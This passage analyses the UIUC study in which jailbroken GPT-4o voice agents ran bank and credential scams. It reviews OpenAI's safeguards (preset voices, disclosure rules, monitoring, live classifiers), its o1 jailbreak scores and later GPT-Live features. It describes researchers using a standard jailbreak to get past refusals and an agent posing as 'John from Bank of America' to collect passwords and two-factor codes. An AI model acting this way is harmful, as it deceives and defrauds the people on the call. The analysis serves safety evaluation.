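If GPT-4o refuses to take a password during a call, the theft goes no further, however convincing the caller has been. GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle login details in the study, but Fang and colleagues overcame this with a standard jailbreak. They did not report how often it refused without one, so the study can't show how much refusals would hinder a less knowledgeable scammer. It is also hard to refuse only scams, because a real company's phone agent may need to take a customer's details and enter a code too. The developer writes the agent's instructions, so a scammer in that role can describe the job as account security.

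Limiting developers to the API's six preset voices prevented them from imitating a particular person. That would block a call like the sister's in the survey by Heiding and colleagues, which relied on a cloned voice. It does nothing against a caller posing as bank staff, because customers don't know what the bank's employees sound like. None of the five UIUC scams needed a particular person's voice.

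OpenAI's usage policies banned using the API's output to spam, mislead or harm others, and required developers to make clear to users that they were talking to an AI unless the context made it obvious. In the published record of the bank transfer, the agent introduced itself as "John from Bank of America", which would have broken both rules on a real call. A company's terms will not deter someone who is already breaking the law, so the policies matter mainly because they give OpenAI grounds to close an account once it notices the abuse.

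At the launch, OpenAI promised automated monitoring, with human review of the inputs and outputs it flagged. This safeguard had the best chance of catching a jailbroken agent because it does not depend on the model refusing. A caller who claims to be from a bank and asks for a username, password and two-factor code within three minutes follows a fairly recognisable pattern.

The paper does not say whether monitoring flagged the researchers' accounts. The researchers completed all 25 runs, so they were not permanently locked out, but 25 short calls are easy to miss. The same monitoring might catch someone making thousands. Human review also takes time, so it probably protects a scammer's later victims more than the first.

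OpenAI also said that outside testers had examined the API before launch and found no high-risk gaps that its existing protections did not cover. The study does not directly contradict this, since jailbreaks were a known weakness and OpenAI did not say what it counted as high risk. But the researchers got past one of those protections with a standard prompt. The *GPT-4o system card* lists audio risks that include identifying speakers and generating unauthorised voices. Those risks come from speech itself, whereas the UIUC agents were dangerous because they combined speech with a browser.

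### OpenAI's answer and the o1 scores

OpenAI responded to the study in November 2024 through the security news site BleepingComputer, whose article Digitpatrox reproduced in *ChatGPT-4o can be used for autonomous voice-based scams*. A spokesperson said the company was constantly making ChatGPT better at stopping attempts to trick it, and that papers like this one help with that work. The spokesperson also called o1, a new model then in preview, OpenAI's "most capable and safest yet".

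The article reported that the newer o1-preview scored 93% to GPT-4o's 71% on a set of demanding safety tests, and 84% to 22% on a jailbreak test. Both pairs of figures appear in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, more than five weeks before the UIUC paper. The same document contains results that the article left out.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
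| Standard harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Challenging harmful requests | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| Advice about non-violent wrongdoing (part of the challenging set) | 68.8% | 96.1% |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| StrongREJECT jailbreak test | 22.0% | 84.0% |

For the challenging set, OpenAI gave the models requests for harmful content, and an automated grader checked whether each answer broke the company's policies. The requests covered severe harassment, sexual content, and advice about violent and non-violent wrongdoing. Fraud presumably falls under non-violent wrongdoing, where o1-preview made the second-largest gain of the five categories.

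StrongREJECT is an academic test of resistance to common jailbreaks. For each harmful request, OpenAI scored the model only against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques. The 22% score is therefore closer to a worst case, in which the attacker already knows which technique to use, than to the share of all jailbreaks that GPT-4o resisted.

### Whether the answer addressed the study

The scores do not resolve the problem the study identified. In November 2024, developers could not build voice agents on o1, and the tests did not resemble a scam call. Nothing in OpenAI's statement indicated that the company had fixed or withdrawn the model the researchers used.

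o1-preview could not hold a live spoken conversation. When it released the model, OpenAI (2024) told developers that they could not yet use it with function calling or streaming. The company's documentation, quoted in the developer forum thread *O1 is useless (for us and our use cases)*, described it as text only. A developer could have put o1-preview into the older chain of models, but they would have needed a substitute for function calling, and the victim would have had to wait while the model reasoned before each reply. Function calling arrived later with the full o1 model, as announced in OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers*.

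The tests did not cover spoken, tool-using agents either. o1-preview accepted only text, so its scores could not reflect spoken requests. The tests also measured whether the model recognised harmful requests from the person using it, but in a scam call that person is the victim and the harmful instructions come from the developer. Many steps in a scam, such as filling in a field or clicking a button, look harmless on their own. A model that reliably refuses to explain how fraud works might still enter a two-factor code if its instructions describe this as a security check.

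Even in text, testers could often get past o1-preview's refusals. OpenAI (2024) reported in the model's system card that when testers used automated methods to rework requests it had at first refused, the model resisted only 44% of the time. The company acknowledged that robustness against jailbreaks "remains a challenge".

OpenAI's statement announced no change to GPT-4o, the model in the study, or to the Realtime API. This is the most serious weakness in its answer, because scammers can keep making calls with GPT-4o, even if a newer model is safer, unless OpenAI fixes or withdraws it. BleepingComputer could only presume that the company would phase out older models in time. The spokesperson's remarks were also about ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product, whereas the researchers used the API, where developers write the model's instructions.

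OpenAI's position is more convincing as a claim about where its models were heading. The researchers had needed only a standard jailbreak, so a large gain against common jailbreaks was relevant to the weakness they found. The gain also came from a training method that OpenAI could use again. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes teaching the o-series models the text of the company's safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before answering. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the next models in the series did about as well as o1 on jailbreak tests.

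In OpenAI's own test, o1-preview answered 93% of harmless but borderline requests, compared with 91% for GPT-4o, so it did not become safer simply by refusing more. This matters for voice agents because honest businesses sometimes need to handle customers' account details, and they could not use a model that refused every such request. In November 2024, however, OpenAI had not shown that the same gains would carry over to a voice agent with a browser.

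### Phone calling and live monitoring

The first notable change after the statement came in February 2025, when OpenAI removed its cap on simultaneous sessions, making large-scale calling easier. At launch, the cap had been about 100 sessions for developers in the highest usage tier and lower for everyone else. OpenAI had always planned to raise it for larger customers and did not describe it as a protection against fraud. The cap would have been weak protection anyway, since 100 sessions running three-minute calls can handle 2,000 calls an hour.

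The general release in August 2025 added built-in phone calling and stronger monitoring, which OpenAI described as automated classifiers that check live sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks its content rules. The earlier launch announcement had mentioned monitoring and human review but not ending calls in progress. Ending a call can protect the person on the line. OpenAI did not publish how often the classifiers catch scams or wrongly stop honest calls. It kept the preset voices, the ban on deception and the requirement to disclose AI. The August announcement did not mention the UIUC study.

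OpenAI also offered developers tools for adding their own safeguards. According to The Next Web (2026), businesses using the voice models released in May 2026 still had to do much of this work themselves. Leaving it to them is reasonable when the company is honest, but it offers no protection against a developer who is running the scam.

### What OpenAI reported about scammers

In *Scam operations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that it had banned scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce content for social media and fake investment sites. All the scam operations OpenAI had banned that year used AI mainly to do familiar work faster and on a larger scale. None of the cases it described involved a voice agent making phone calls.

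The bans show that monitoring accounts can work, though OpenAI reported that large scam centres very often try to start again after being disrupted. The report covers only the scammers OpenAI caught, so it can't rule out that scammers were using its models for calls. The Balonx kit, which used GPT-4o-mini, suggests that some criminals at least tried.

OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. OpenAI did not explain how it made the estimate, and the true ratio would be lower if it failed to detect some scam use. The ratio also counts uses without measuring their effects, so one person checking a suspicious text message might count the same as a scammer writing a message to send to thousands of people.

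According to the same report, people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions" of times a month. If both figures refer to the same kind of use, scammers must use ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month.

### Voice models and rules in late 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, and published safety tests based on spoken requests. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the main model, GPT-Live-1, gave safe answers to 97% of users' recorded requests involving illicit behaviour, compared with 74% for ChatGPT's previous voice model. On artificially generated requests, the scores were 97% and 63%.

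These results support OpenAI's earlier optimism, but they probably overstate the improvement. The company built the tests around requests that its previous voice models had handled badly or seemed likely to handle badly, which would lower those models' scores. Testers also tried scams and manipulation, but the card gives no separate results for them. The published scores measure how the model responds to a user with a harmful request, so they still don't show what it would do if a developer instructed it to deceive the person on the call.

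Outside the model, OpenAI's system can interrupt an unsafe answer, play a spoken warning or end the conversation. Later that month the company added a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies audio as AI-generated, to supported GPT-Live speech. The update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says a public tool can detect the watermark in audio files. This could help an investigator who has a recording, but a victim is unlikely to check the audio during a call.

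OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-Live-1 in September, with phone support and custom voices, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The custom voices loosened one of the original safeguards. ChatGPT's voice feature had launched with a fixed set of voices, as CMOtech US reported, but developers can now create new ones. OpenAI's documentation says eligible customers can also have the model replicate a voice from a short recording. Protection against imitating a particular person therefore depends partly on how carefully OpenAI vets those customers.

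OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) that the model recognises letters and digits more reliably, which would help with the mishearing that caused many of the UIUC failures. It can also pass complex tasks to a second model, chosen by the developer, without interrupting the conversation. In a bank scam, the second model could operate the website while GPT-Live talked to the victim. According to OpenAI's system card, delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it, so a scammer would have a reason to choose the model that refuses least.
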